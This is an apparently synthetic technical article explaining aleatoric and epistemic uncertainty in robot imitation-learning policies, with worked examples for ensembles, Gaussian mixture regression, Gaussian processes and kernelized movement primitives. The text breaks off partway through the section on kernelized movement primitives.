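# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in learned robot policies, and how robots use them to yield, ask or hand over

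## Two reasons a robot can be unsure what to do

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a way of programming a robot by example instead of writing out its motions in code. A person performs the task several times, often by guiding the robot's arm by hand or by operating the robot remotely, and the robot records each performance as a demonstration. A learning algorithm then fits a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next, to the demonstrations. The observations may be camera images, the position of an object or the time since the task began. The actions may be motor commands or target positions for the robot's hand.

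*Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives* (Silvério, Huang and colleagues, 2019) treats each demonstration as a series of inputs paired with outputs. An input might be the time or the pose of a person working beside the robot, and an output might be the position of the robot's hand. The outputs trace a path called a trajectory. Since no two demonstrations match exactly, many methods keep a distribution over trajectories. For each input, they store a mean output and a covariance matrix, a table showing how much each predicted quantity varies and how the quantities vary together. Given a new input, the policy returns a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to possible actions. For a robot reaching towards a cup, the prediction might be 0.30 m forward with a standard deviation of 0.10 m.

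That standard deviation can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty ("relating to chance") is the spread in the right action, given the model's inputs, that remains however many demonstrations people collect. Someone wiping a table sometimes starts at the left edge and sometimes near the middle, and a thousand demonstrations will show about the same spread as fifty. Epistemic uncertainty ("relating to knowledge") comes from having too little relevant data, and it shrinks as people collect more of it. A robot whose demonstrations all show cups on a table has epistemic uncertainty about a cup on a high shelf, because no demonstration shows how to reach it, even though there may be only one right way.

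In their widely used survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. A person who does not know whether "kichwa" means head or tail may be just as unsure as someone waiting for a coin to land, but only the first can resolve the uncertainty by checking a dictionary. They also concede that if a system must decide at once, the source of its uncertainty may not affect the best choice. The source starts to matter when the system can refuse, delay, or act to learn more. A robot can often do all of these, since it can stop, ask, or request another demonstration.

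### Where the spread in demonstrations comes from

Aleatoric uncertainty has more than one source. Some of the spread in demonstrations is noise, such as a trembling hand or a position sensor that reads a few millimetres off. Nobody intended these differences, so a policy should smooth them out.

Other variation is harmless because the task does not require precision at that point. A person bringing a brush to a board may swing it high or low on the way, as long as it arrives in the right place. A robot can use this variation to judge how precise it needs to be. Silvério and colleagues have their robot track the mean of the demonstrations closely where they agree and loosely where they vary.

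Demonstrations can also vary because there is a real choice between paths. Suppose a box stands in the way and half the demonstrations pass 0.10 m to its left, half 0.10 m to its right. Each path is precise, but their average runs into the box. The sideways position has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and harmless variation around a clear, straight path can produce the same two numbers. A robot that stores only a mean and a variance therefore cannot tell whether to take the middle path or avoid it. It needs a model that can represent two separate peaks.

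More demonstrations improve the estimate of this spread but do not reduce the spread itself. Li and colleagues, in *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reliability Analysis*, give the example of wind loads on buildings. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, so their model of the randomness is also uncertain and improves as records accumulate. Similarly, a policy fitted to five demonstrations may be badly wrong about how much people's movements vary.

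### Splitting the variance

One common way to estimate both quantities uses an ensemble, meaning several models that engineers train separately on the same data. For a given situation each model predicts a mean action and a variance around it. The law of total variance, applied to a set of equally weighted models, then gives

total variance = mean of the models' variances + variance of the models' means.

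The mean of the variances estimates the aleatoric part, since it is the spread that would remain if one of the models were correct and the robot knew which one. The variance of the means estimates the epistemic part, because the models should agree where demonstrations are plentiful and extrapolate differently in unfamiliar situations.

Take three models that predict how far the robot should reach.

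| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 m | 0.18, 0.30, 0.42 m |
| Standard deviation of each model | 0.10 m | 0.02 m |
| Mean of the variances (aleatoric) | 0.0100 m² | 0.0004 m² |
| Variance of the means (epistemic) | 0 | 0.0096 m² |
| Total variance | 0.0100 m² | 0.0100 m² |

In case A each model has a variance of 0.10² = 0.01 square metres, and the means coincide, so disagreement between the models adds nothing. In case B each model has a variance of 0.02² = 0.0004 square metres. The means lie 0.12 m below, at, and 0.12 m above their average, so disagreement adds (0.0144 + 0 + 0.0144) / 3 = 0.0096 square metres. Both cases have an overall mean of 0.30 m and a total variance of 0.01 square metres, but that variance is entirely aleatoric in case A and 96% epistemic in case B.

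The robot should act differently in the two cases. In case A, another demonstration of the same reach would help little. If the distance is free to vary, the robot can aim for 0.30 m and give way when someone nudges its arm. If the task requires one exact distance each time, the robot needs a new input, such as a better view of the cup, because its current inputs do not determine the answer. In case B, every model predicts a precise reach, but the predictions contradict one another. If the robot aims for 0.30 m, it is betting that the middle model is right. It should instead slow down or stop, and then ask, hand control to a person, or request a demonstration from this situation. A demonstration that ended at 0.41 m would nearly rule out two of the three models.

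The two kinds of uncertainty also lead to different errors over repeated attempts. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who mistakes one kind of uncertainty for the other may overlook this. If the robot reaches for ten cups in case A, aiming at 0.30 m each time, its errors fall on both sides because the right distance varies from cup to cup, and some attempts succeed. In case B, if the model that predicts 0.42 m is correct, the same aim falls about 0.12 m short all ten times.

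The same calculation works for quantities other than actions. *Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration* (Lines, 2019) applied it to PILCO, a method that learns control by trial and error and plans with a learned model of the machine's motion. PILCO uses only the total uncertainty about how well a policy will perform, so it may explore states that are merely noisy, where it would learn little. On three pendulum tasks, Lines found that when PILCO was learning efficiently, it chose policies with a high epistemic share of that total.

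### Splitting the entropy

Variance suits a distance in metres. For a choice such as left or right, researchers more often use entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and one bit when two outcomes are equally likely. The split works much as before. Start with the entropy of the prediction averaged over all plausible models, subtract the average entropy of the individual models, and what remains is the epistemic part:

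H(a | s) − E[H(a | s, w)] = I(a; w | s)

Here a is the action, s is what the robot observes, w is the model's parameters, and E averages over the parameter values that the demonstrations leave plausible. The right-hand side is the mutual information between action and parameters. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who trace this measure to Depeweg and colleagues (2018), describe it as how much one would learn about the parameters by finding out the true outcome.

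For example, two models might each predict whether the robot should go left or right at the box. If both give each direction a probability of one half, the averaged prediction and each model's prediction have one bit of entropy, so the mutual information is zero and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model gives left a probability of one and the other gives right a probability of one, the averaged prediction still has one bit of entropy, but each model's prediction has none. The mutual information is then one bit, and all the uncertainty is epistemic.

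Both formulas can miss one kind of epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, which is doubt about which model of a given type is best, and model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether that type is right at all. Disagreement among models of a single type reflects only approximation uncertainty. Suppose an engineer fits three models to the left-and-right demonstrations, and each can represent only a single peak. All three will predict the middle of the box, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 m. Because they agree, the result looks like case A, with no epistemic uncertainty, and the robot drives into the box.

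### The boundary moves with the model's inputs

Aleatoric uncertainty is defined "given the model's inputs", so it can change when the inputs do. Suppose the box is sometimes a little to the left of the robot's path and sometimes a little to the right, and people always pass on the open side. If the policy receives only the robot's joint angles, people's choices look random, and even ten thousand demonstrations will leave the odds at one half. If the policy also receives images from a camera that shows the box, the side becomes predictable, even though people behave as they did before.

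Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the two kinds of uncertainty depend on the setting, meaning the inputs, the outputs, the type of model and the process that generates the data. In their example, two classes overlap when a model sees one feature and separate cleanly once it sees a second. Adding the second feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. Similarly, if a policy that reads only joint angles is given a camera, it also has to handle unfamiliar lighting and unfamiliar boxes.

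Like a new sensor, a richer model can shift the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that such a model may resolve apparent noise into structure by tracking hidden variables. For instance, a policy with a memory of the last few seconds might pick up that a person who has begun to lean left will go left. Conversation can shift the boundary too. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents built from language models, considers a chatbot that lacks some fact about its user. The uncertainty is irreducible, and so counts as aleatoric, if the conversation is frozen at a given moment, but it counts as epistemic once the chatbot can ask a follow-up question. In the same way, a robot's uncertainty about which way a person will go counts as epistemic if the robot can ask "which side?"

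Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen build this relativity into their definitions. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a refined model could reduce it, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if the modeller sees no such possibility. They still think the labels are useful in practice because the labels show where effort could reduce uncertainty.

### Whether two categories are enough

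Some researchers doubt that these two terms are adequate for all the ways machine learning uses them. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the field uses each word for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" may mean the uncertainty a model would keep after unlimited data, the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, or the average entropy of the individual models. These quantities can coincide but generally differ. With limited data, the average entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be a very poor one. Mutual information can likewise be a very poor estimate of the uncertainty that more data would remove.

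Their alternative starts with a decision and a loss, which is a number for how bad each action would be in each circumstance. Uncertainty is then the loss the system expects from its best available action, given its own beliefs. This expected loss is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if it is a logarithmic loss on predicted probabilities. The two measures are therefore compatible, and differ in how they score mistakes. The reducible part is the uncertainty the system can expect to remove by collecting particular new data and learning from them with its actual learning method.

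Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turns this complaint into a proof. Textbooks commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. Young constructs a case where the definition and the measure conflict. All the training examples come from one situation, where the outcomes are coin flips, but the prediction is for another, where a fixed but unknown bit determines the outcome. The mutual information stays at one bit however large the training set grows, but a single observation from the other situation reduces it to zero. A household robot could easily face a similar problem. If every demonstration shows mugs, ten thousand of them may not reveal where the owner keeps the wine glasses, while one demonstration with a wine glass would.

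Young therefore splits the epistemic category in two, according to whether more data of the same kind would help or only data from somewhere else. In practice the division is gradual, because when a small fraction of the examples comes from the situation in question, the number needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. If one demonstration in a thousand involves a glass, another hundred ordinary ones will add almost nothing about glasses. This seems the most useful of the criticisms for robots, because it helps decide which demonstrations to request. It also explains why the definition of epistemic uncertainty has to refer to relevant data, not just more data.

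In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) reply to Bickford Smith and colleagues. They agree that one should start from a loss, but argue that the familiar aleatoric and epistemic terms then follow from it and need no separate defence. They score reality against the outcomes each model predicts, average over the models, and show that the result always splits into a bias, an epistemic term and an aleatoric term. A logarithmic loss yields the entropy formula above. On this account, the many competing measures in the literature mostly result from different losses. Alamri and colleagues also cite Sale and colleagues (2026), who defend the distinction and blame its troubles on the limits of current mathematical frameworks.

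The bias is the main concern on a real robot. With squared error, it is the squared distance between the models' average prediction and the true mean. In case B, if the true mean is 0.30 m, the bias is zero and the three parts add up to 0.01 square metres. If the true mean is 0.40 m, the bias adds another 0.01 and doubles the sum, but the two terms that the robot can compute do not change. Alamri and colleagues accept that the bias generally cannot be computed without knowing the truth, and they class it as a check against reality rather than a form of uncertainty. Other researchers they discuss count it as epistemic and conclude that current estimates are incomplete. Either way, if the models agree on the wrong reach, the robot cannot detect the error by measuring how much they disagree.

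The reply explains why so many measures coexist, but it does not answer the objection that estimates from limited data can be far off. It also leaves Young's wine-glass problem unsolved, since mutual information does not indicate which new data would help.

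## What Gaussian mixtures and Gaussian processes each measure

Gaussian mixtures and Gaussian processes are two long-established ways to turn demonstrations into a mean trajectory with a variance around it. A mixture's variance is large where the demonstrations differ, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty, while a Gaussian process's variance is large where no demonstration lies nearby, so it measures epistemic uncertainty. The two are easy to confuse because both appear on a graph as a shaded band around a line. *Probabilistic Learning of Torque Controllers from Kinematic and Force Constraints* (Silvério, Huang and colleagues, 2017) fitted both models to the same points and described the two variances as complementary. *Fast Non-Parametric Heteroscedastic Imitation Learning With Geometric Priors* (Mühlbauer, Sachtler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the two families.

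### Gaussian mixture regression

A Gaussian is the familiar bell-shaped distribution, which a mean and a covariance matrix describe completely. To fit a mixture of them, engineers first pair inputs with outputs. Every recorded moment of every demonstration becomes one point that holds both, for example the height of a person's hand (input) and the height of the robot's hand (output) while the person passes it a tool. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation then covers the cloud of points with a chosen number of Gaussians. It works out how probable it is that each Gaussian produced each point, refits the Gaussians to the points weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. The result is a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a joint density of input x and output y:

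p(x, y) = ∑ₖ πₖ N(x, y; μₖ, Sₖ)

Component k has a weight πₖ, a mean μₖ and a covariance matrix Sₖ. The mean consists of an average input aₖ and an average output bₖ. The covariance matrix consists of the input covariance Aₖ, the output covariance Bₖ and the covariance Cₖ between inputs and outputs.

Gaussian mixture regression (GMR) predicts the output by fixing the input in this joint density. Each component on its own gives a straight-line prediction with a constant covariance:

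mₖ(x) = bₖ + Cₖ Aₖ⁻¹ (x − aₖ)

Vₖ = Bₖ − Cₖ Aₖ⁻¹ Cₖᵀ

The first formula adjusts the component's average output for how far the input lies from the component's average input. The second takes the component's spread in output and subtracts the part that the input explains.

Suppose one component summarises all the demonstrations of passing a tool. The person's hand and the robot's hand both have an average height of 1.0 m and a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the correlation between their heights is 0.8. Then A and B are both 0.01 square metres, and C is 0.008. If the person's hand is at 1.1 m, the predicted height for the robot's hand is 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.08 m. The variance is 0.01 − 0.008²/0.01 = 0.0036 square metres, so the standard deviation is 0.06 m. This is smaller than the original 0.10 m because it measures the spread only among demonstrations in which the person's hand was at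 the same height.

With several components, a weight called the responsibility sets each component's share in the prediction at x:

hₖ(x) = πₖ N(x; aₖ, Aₖ) / ∑ⱼ πⱼ N(x; aⱼ, Aⱼ)

Jaquier, Ginsbourger and Calinon (2019), in *Learning from demonstration with model-based Gaussian process*, then combine the components using the laws of total mean and total covariance. Their result is equivalent to

m(x) = ∑ₖ hₖ(x) mₖ(x)

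V(x) = ∑ₖ hₖ(x) Vₖ + ∑ₖ hₖ(x) (mₖ(x) − m(x)) (mₖ(x) − m(x))ᵀ

These formulas are still commonly used. *LOPAL* (2026), a method for learning from imperfect demonstrations, uses GMR's predicted mean and variance to set a reference value two standard deviations above the mean.

The covariance V(x) has the same form as the variance of an ensemble, but both of its terms are aleatoric. The components of a mixture describe different parts of the data and can all be right at once, unlike the members of an ensemble, which are competing models of the same data. In the earlier example, demonstrations pass 0.10 m to either side of a box. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.02 m, two components with equal responsibility give a variance of 0.0004 + 0.01 = 0.0104 square metres, nearly all of it from the gap between the two means.

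Their combined mean is again the middle of the box, but the full mixture still has two peaks, and a robot could pick one of them. *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Dynamic-, Trajectory- and Vision-based Virtual Fixtures* (2025), a paper on software guides that steer an operator's hand, makes this point by describing GMR as a mixture of experts joined by "or". The two peaks are lost only when an engineer reduces the mixture to one mean and one covariance, as many controllers require.

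V(x) is a full matrix, so it also contains correlations between outputs. Suppose the forward and sideways positions of the robot's hand each have a standard deviation of 0.05 m, with a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation is then about 0.07 m along one diagonal and only 0.016 m along the other. A robot that stored only the two variances would treat a 0.05 m error along either diagonal as equally normal, although no demonstrator strayed that far along the second.

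In their 2017 paper, Silvério and colleagues used this kind of variance to identify what mattered at each stage of a task. Demonstrators guided a robot arm four times through closing a cocktail shaker and then shaking it. The researchers fitted one mixture to the contact forces and another to the joint angles and velocities, with time as the input. The forces were consistent between 5 and 10 seconds, when the demonstrators pressed the shaker shut, and the wrist angle was consistent after 15 seconds, when they shook it. The robot computed one torque command for each kind of target and weighted each by the inverse of its covariance, so it switched from pressing to shaking without anyone programming the switch.

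### Where the mixture's covariance misleads

Suppose the person in the earlier example holds the tool at 2.0 m, ten standard deviations above the average height in the demonstrations. The formula predicts 1.80 m for the robot's hand, with the same standard deviation of 0.06 m as before. Each component's mean keeps changing linearly with x, but its covariance stays the same at any distance from the demonstrations because x does not appear in Vₖ. The robot would therefore reach with the precision it learned at chest height, even though nobody has shown it a handover at this height.

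Adding components does not help. At 2.0 m the density N(x; aₖ, Aₖ) is tiny for every component, which would be a useful warning, but the division in the responsibility formula removes it. The shares must add up to one, so the least improbable component's share is close to one. Silvério and colleagues, in the 2019 paper on kernelized movement primitives, describe the result as defaulting to the covariance of the closest component. Distance here is measured in each component's own standard deviations, so a broad component can count as closer than a narrow one whose centre is nearer. In an example by Jaquier and colleagues, five demonstrations of a path shaped like the letter B last two seconds, and GMR extrapolates the path and its variance beyond that.

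The covariance can also be wrong near the data when there are few demonstrations. If demonstrations are independent and Gaussian at a given moment, a standard deviation computed from three of them will fall between about 0.16 and 1.9 times the true value 95% of the time. Jaquier and colleagues used three demonstrations to teach a robot to put a peg in a hole. GMR gives the estimated spread but doesn't indicate how uncertain that estimate is.

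The measured spread also depends on how the data are prepared. In the cocktail experiment, Silvério and colleagues first aligned the joint recordings with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses recordings in time so that matching movements coincide. Without that step, if two people shook in the same way but half a beat apart, the difference in timing would look like a difference in wrist position. The number of components also affects the spread, because when a single broad Gaussian covers a bend in the path, its spread includes part of the bend. The researchers chose 7 components for the forces and 15 for the joints by trial and error.

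### Distributions over whole trajectories

In *Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (2013), Paraschos, Daniel and colleagues capture the same kind of spread by another route. They describe each demonstration as a weighted sum of fixed bumps, called basis functions, spaced along the duration of the movement. A short list of weights w then stands for a whole trajectory. Different demonstrations have different weights, so the method fits a Gaussian to the weights, with mean μ and covariance W. At time t, the positions and velocities of the joints have

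mean = Ψₜᵀ μ and covariance = Ψₜᵀ W Ψₜ + Σ

where Ψₜ holds the values of the basis functions at that time and Σ is the covariance of the observation noise. The weights for all joints sit in one list, so W also records how the joints vary together.

W also links different moments. If people who start high tend to finish high, the model includes that tendency. When an engineer requires the robot to pass through a new point at one moment, the rest of the path adjusts sensibly. GMR has no covariance between different moments. Jaquier and colleagues found that forcing it through new points produced a discontinuous trajectory, which they did not run on their robot.

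As a measure of uncertainty, though, the distribution over weights has much the same limits as GMR. Paraschos and colleagues note that it takes several demonstrations to learn, whereas some earlier methods could copy a movement from one. With more demonstrations, W settles at the true spread and does not shrink to zero. In its basic form, the model's only input is the progress of the movement. Every execution covers the same range of that input, so moving the cup to a high shelf does not change the variance.

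### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) rests on a different assumption, namely that a single unknown function links input to output and that each recorded output is the value of that function plus noise. The GP is a probability distribution over such functions. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other, and it usually falls towards zero as the inputs move apart. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, suggest picturing the fit as drawing random functions and rejecting those that disagree with the data. The formulas reach the same result directly:

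mean(x) = cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c

K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, c holds those between x and each training input, y lists the recorded outputs, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The function's variance at x is its prior value, k(x, x), minus the amount by which the demonstrations reduce uncertainty about the function there.

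An example with one recorded point shows the effect. Outputs are measured in units of 0.10 m, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance σ² is 0.01, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and the length-scale ℓ is 0.1 m. The matrix K + σ²I is then the number 1.01, and the variance at distance d from the recorded input is 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)/1.01.

| Distance from the recorded input | Kernel value | Variance | Standard deviation |
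|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 m | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 m | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 m | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 0.2 m from the demonstration, the variance is nearly back to its prior value. Repeating the demonstration barely reduces the variance at the inputs around it. Ten thousand recordings at the same input would reduce the variance there practically to zero, but at 0.1 m only from 0.636 to 0.632. Young's wine-glass problem requires this behaviour, because the variance stays high until someone demonstrates in the right place.

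A Gaussian process's mean also returns to its prior value away from the data, so engineers can set that value to a safe default. After the cocktail task, Silvério and colleagues taught a robot to help with painting from one demonstration of receiving a paint roller and one of painting strokes. The input was the position of the user's right hand, and the prior mean was a safe, neutral posture. In the run they report, the models for both tasks had high variance while the user worked away from the two demonstrated places, and the robot kept its neutral posture. When the user's hand entered one of those places, the variance of the matching model dropped and that model took over. A mixture would have been a poor choice, because one demonstration can't show how much people vary, and GMR's variance would not have risen between the two places.

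The variance grows faster when the length-scale is shorter. In the one-point example, the variance at 0.1 m is 0.98 with a length-scale of 0.05 m, 0.64 with 0.1 m and 0.11 with 0.3 m. The length-scale is an assumption about how fast the right action changes from place to place, so a GP's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is only as good as that assumption.

### Why the variance misses disagreement

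Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the variance of a Gaussian process's prediction depends only on where the inputs lie. The recorded outputs y affect the mean but not the variance, which Rasmussen and Williams point out is a property of the Gaussian distribution.

If the GP from the example is given two demonstrations at the same input, one passing the box a unit (0.10 m) to the left and the other a unit to the right, the predicted mean is zero and the variance is 0.005, a standard deviation of about 7 mm. Two demonstrations that both went straight ahead would have given the same mean and variance. Predicting where the next demonstrator will go requires adding the noise variance of 0.01, but that is also the same in both cases. *A probabilistic data-driven model for planar pushing* (2017), which models how objects slide when a robot pushes them, similarly explains that in a standard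 GP, the part of the variance that changes with the input reflects only the regression error, while the noise of the process itself is constant.

The outputs do affect a GP's variance indirectly, because engineers usually choose the length-scale and the noise level to make the recorded data as probable as possible. If demonstrators disagree, the fitted noise rises by the same amount everywhere. *Gaussian-Process-based Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2020) illustrates this with a manipulation task whose start and end positions are tightly constrained while the path between them is free. A standard GP reproduced the mean well but underestimated the spread with one setting and overestimated it with another.

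The fitting procedure can also attribute the same variation to either noise or the underlying function. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then refitted the noise with the length-scale held at a wrong value. With a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, and differences between neighbouring points became sharp bends in the function. With a length-scale of 3, it rose to 0.89, and the fit attributed most of the structure to noise. The data clearly favoured the correct length-scale over both alternatives, but the correct kind of model was available here. A robot with a handful of demonstrations may have much less evidence for separating noise from structure.

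Even epistemic uncertainty can be misleadingly low if the inputs leave out what changed. Jaquier and colleagues tested a multi-output GP, which predicts several outputs jointly, on their peg-in-hole task, with time as the input. After the demonstrations, they lowered the hole by 20 cm, put an obstacle in the way and specified a few new points for the robot to pass through. The GP's variance stayed low along the whole trajectory because the demonstrations had covered every moment of it, so the robot was stiff throughout. The robot also missed the hole because the GP's path ran almost straight between the new points and approached the hole from the side.

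### Learning the noise as well

A heteroscedastic GP allows the noise to change with the input. Goldberg, Williams and Bishop (1998), in *Regression with Input-dependent Noise*, add a second GP, which models the logarithm of the noise variance so that the variance itself is always positive. If r(x) is the noise variance at x and R is a diagonal matrix of its values at the training inputs, the predictive variance becomes

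variance(x) = [k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + R)⁻¹ c] + r(x)

The bracketed term is the epistemic variance and r(x) is the aleatoric variance, so a robot can now read each separately from one model. The epistemic estimate also improves, because it now accounts for noisy demonstrations being less informative. If the noise variance in the one-point example were 0.5 instead of 0.01, the epistemic variance at the recorded input would be 0.33, and reducing it to about 0.05 would take a total of ten demonstrations there.

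The noise is hard to estimate because nobody observes it directly. Estimating it requires knowing the underlying function, which can't be estimated without knowing how far to trust each point. Goldberg and colleagues handle this by random sampling. They draw a plausible function given the current noise levels, then plausible noise levels given that function, and repeat. They tested this on 60 artificial points from a sine wave whose noise standard deviation rose from 0.5 at one end to 1.5 at the other. They ran 3,000 rounds and discarded the first third, and the estimated noise followed the true rise closely.

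Sampling is slow, so Kersting, Plagemann and colleagues (2007), in *Most Likely Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression*, replace it with a single best guess of the noise levels. They fit an ordinary GP and compare each recorded output with random draws from the GP's prediction at that input. They estimate the noise variance there as half the average squared difference, because the difference between two independent noisy readings has twice the variance of one. A second GP smooths the logarithms of these estimates, and a third fits the original data again using the smoothed noise levels. The procedure repeats from the comparison step until the results settle. It can oscillate instead, but in their experiments it did so only occasionally and near reasonable answers.

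Kersting and colleagues tested their method on held-out data, using a score that penalises both overconfident and underconfident predictions (lower is better). The score improved from 1.57 to 1.46 on data like Goldberg's and from 1.66 to 1.37 on a second artificial set. The error of the mean prediction hardly changed, so the gain came from better estimates of the spread. They report larger gains on two further sets, but those results match almost digit for digit even though one set is artificial and the other comes from laser measurements, so the first two results seem safer to rely on.

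A heteroscedastic GP still predicts a single peak, so at the box it would give a large spread with its mean in the middle. Estimating the noise also requires repeated demonstrations under similar conditions, because one recording isn't enough to tell whether it was typical. *Task-Adaptive Robot Learning from Demonstration with Gaussian Process Models under Replication* (2020) estimates the noise from such repetitions.

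Far from the data, part of what looks like aleatoric uncertainty is epistemic, because the second GP's estimate of r(x) returns to its prior there, just as the first GP's prediction does. In Goldberg's version, this gives a noise variance of around 1 whatever the demonstrators did. The planar-pushing model uses the expected noise, exp(b + v/2), where b is the predicted logarithm of the noise variance and v is the uncertainty about that logarithm. If v grows from 0 to 1 and b stays the same, the reported noise rises by 65%.

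The standard method also takes a lot of computation. Silvério and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, object that it needs two GPs for every output, or 14 for an arm with seven joints. Exact fitting takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points, so doubling the data makes it take roughly eight times as long. Kersting and colleagues show that approximations based on a subset of the points can reduce this time. Separate models also leave out correlations between outputs, so the robot can't distinguish the wide diagonal from the narrow one in the earlier example. Multi-output GPs can link the outputs, but Mühlbauer and colleagues note that with the usual separable kernels the epistemic estimate is a single number, which indicates how unfamiliar the input is but not which outputs are most uncertain.

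Jaquier and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both families by building a GP from a mixture. GMR supplies the prior mean, and the components' covariances set the scale of the kernel. On the altered peg-in-hole task, this model followed the demonstrated approach from above and inserted the peg. It was precise near the newly specified points and more compliant elsewhere, in line with the spread of the demonstrations.

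However, its variance does not measure how far demonstrations are missing. Before new points are added, the variance at x is ∑ₖ hₖ(x)² Vₖ, which settles at one component's covariance far from the data, as GMR's does. Squaring the responsibilities also makes the variance too small where demonstrations split. At the box, the formula gives 0.0002 square metres, about a fiftieth of GMR's 0.0104, because it leaves out the gap between the two means.

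### What each method predicts

The table below follows a comparison in the 2019 paper by Silvério and colleagues, with a row added for probabilistic movement primitives. Their table also includes mixture density networks (a neural method related to GMR that does not capture correlations) and kernelized movement primitives (the only method they list with all three properties).

| Method | Demonstration spread (aleatoric) | Lack of data (epistemic) | Correlations between outputs |
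|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture regression | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probabilistic movement primitives | Yes | No | Yes, and between moments in time |
| GP with constant noise | No, only one overall noise level | Yes | No, if each output has its own GP |
| Heteroscedastic GP | Yes | Yes | No, if each output has its own pair of GPs |

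## Kernelized movement primitives: both kinds in one covariance

A kernelized movement primitive (KMP) summarises the demonstrations with a Gaussian mixture and then predicts with formulas close to those of a Gaussian process. Huang, Rozo and colleagues introduced the method in *Kernelized Movement Primitives* (2017) so that a robot could adapt a learned movement, for instance to get round a new obstacle. Near the data, a KMP's covariance follows the spread of the demonstrations. Silvério and colleagues showed in 2019 that it also grows where data are missing.

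### From demonstrations to a prediction

Engineers first fit a Gaussian mixture to the demonstrations and use GMR to compute a mean and a covariance at N chosen inputs. These inputs, means and covariances form the reference trajectory, and KMP does not use the demonstrations again. If the input is time, the N inputs are usually evenly spaced. If it is something like the position of a person's hand, engineers draw the inputs at random from the mixture. They choose N independently of the number of demonstrations. Silvério and colleagues, for example, computed 500 reference points from seven demonstrations of a handover.

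The prediction at a new input x is

mean(x) = cᵀ (K + λ₁Σ)⁻¹ μ

covariance(x) = (N/λ₂) [k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + λ₂Σ)⁻¹ c]

K and c hold kernel values, as in a Gaussian process, but computed at the reference inputs instead of the recorded ones. μ lists the reference means, Σ holds the reference covariances along its diagonal, and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive numbers that engineers set by hand. With several outputs, each kernel value multiplies an identity matrix, and the prediction is a full covariance matrix.

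KMP replaces the single constant noise variance of a standard GP with the reference covariances, so the mean has to stay close to the reference where the demonstrations agreed and may deviate where they varied. These covariances also contain the correlations GMR estimated between outputs, so KMP can predict those too.

Huang and colleagues derive the formulas by writing the trajectory as a weighted sum of basis functions, as probabilistic movement primitives do, with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. They look for the distribution whose predictions differ least from the reference, with a penalty of strength λ on large weights and large covariances. Kernels then replace the basis functions, so nobody has to define them, which helps when the input has several dimensions. In one test, a robot that assisted with soldering took six numbers as input, the positions of the user's two hands.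 For handwriting, where time was the only input, Huang and colleagues gave the rival method 21 basis functions. A grid with 21 per dimension would need about 86 million for the soldering task.

The covariance part of this derivation has a gap because it relies on a rule for differentiating determinants that holds only for square matrices, and the matrices here are square only if there is a single basis function. With one reference point, an exact solution agrees with the published formula at that point. Far from that point, the exact solution's variance would fall to zero, because the penalty removes any variance that the reference does not require. Mühlbauer and colleagues give a sounder derivation of the formula. They treat the reference means as noisy observations of an unknown function, with λΣ as the noise covariance, and condition a GP on them. The variance then grows away from the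 data because of the GP's prior.

### The limit far from the data

Silvério and colleagues prove that as x moves away from all the reference inputs,

covariance(x) → σ_f² (N/λ₂) I

where σ_f² is the kernel's value at zero distance. Their kernel is σ_f² exp(−d²/l), where d is the distance between two inputs and l sets how quickly the kernel falls. As the distance to the nearest reference input grows, every entry of c therefore tends to zero. The matrix (K + λ₂Σ)⁻¹ does not depend on x, so the whole term that contains c tends to zero as well. What remains is k(x, x), which equals σ_f² for each output, multiplied by N/λ₂.

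This limit doesn't depend on what the demonstrators did, so engineers know it in advance. In the handover task, σ_f² and λ₂ were both 1 and N was 500, which gives a limit of 500. In square metres, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 m, far beyond the reach of any robot arm. The limit is an alarm level, not a forecast of where the hand might go. It is the same for every output, with no correlations between outputs.

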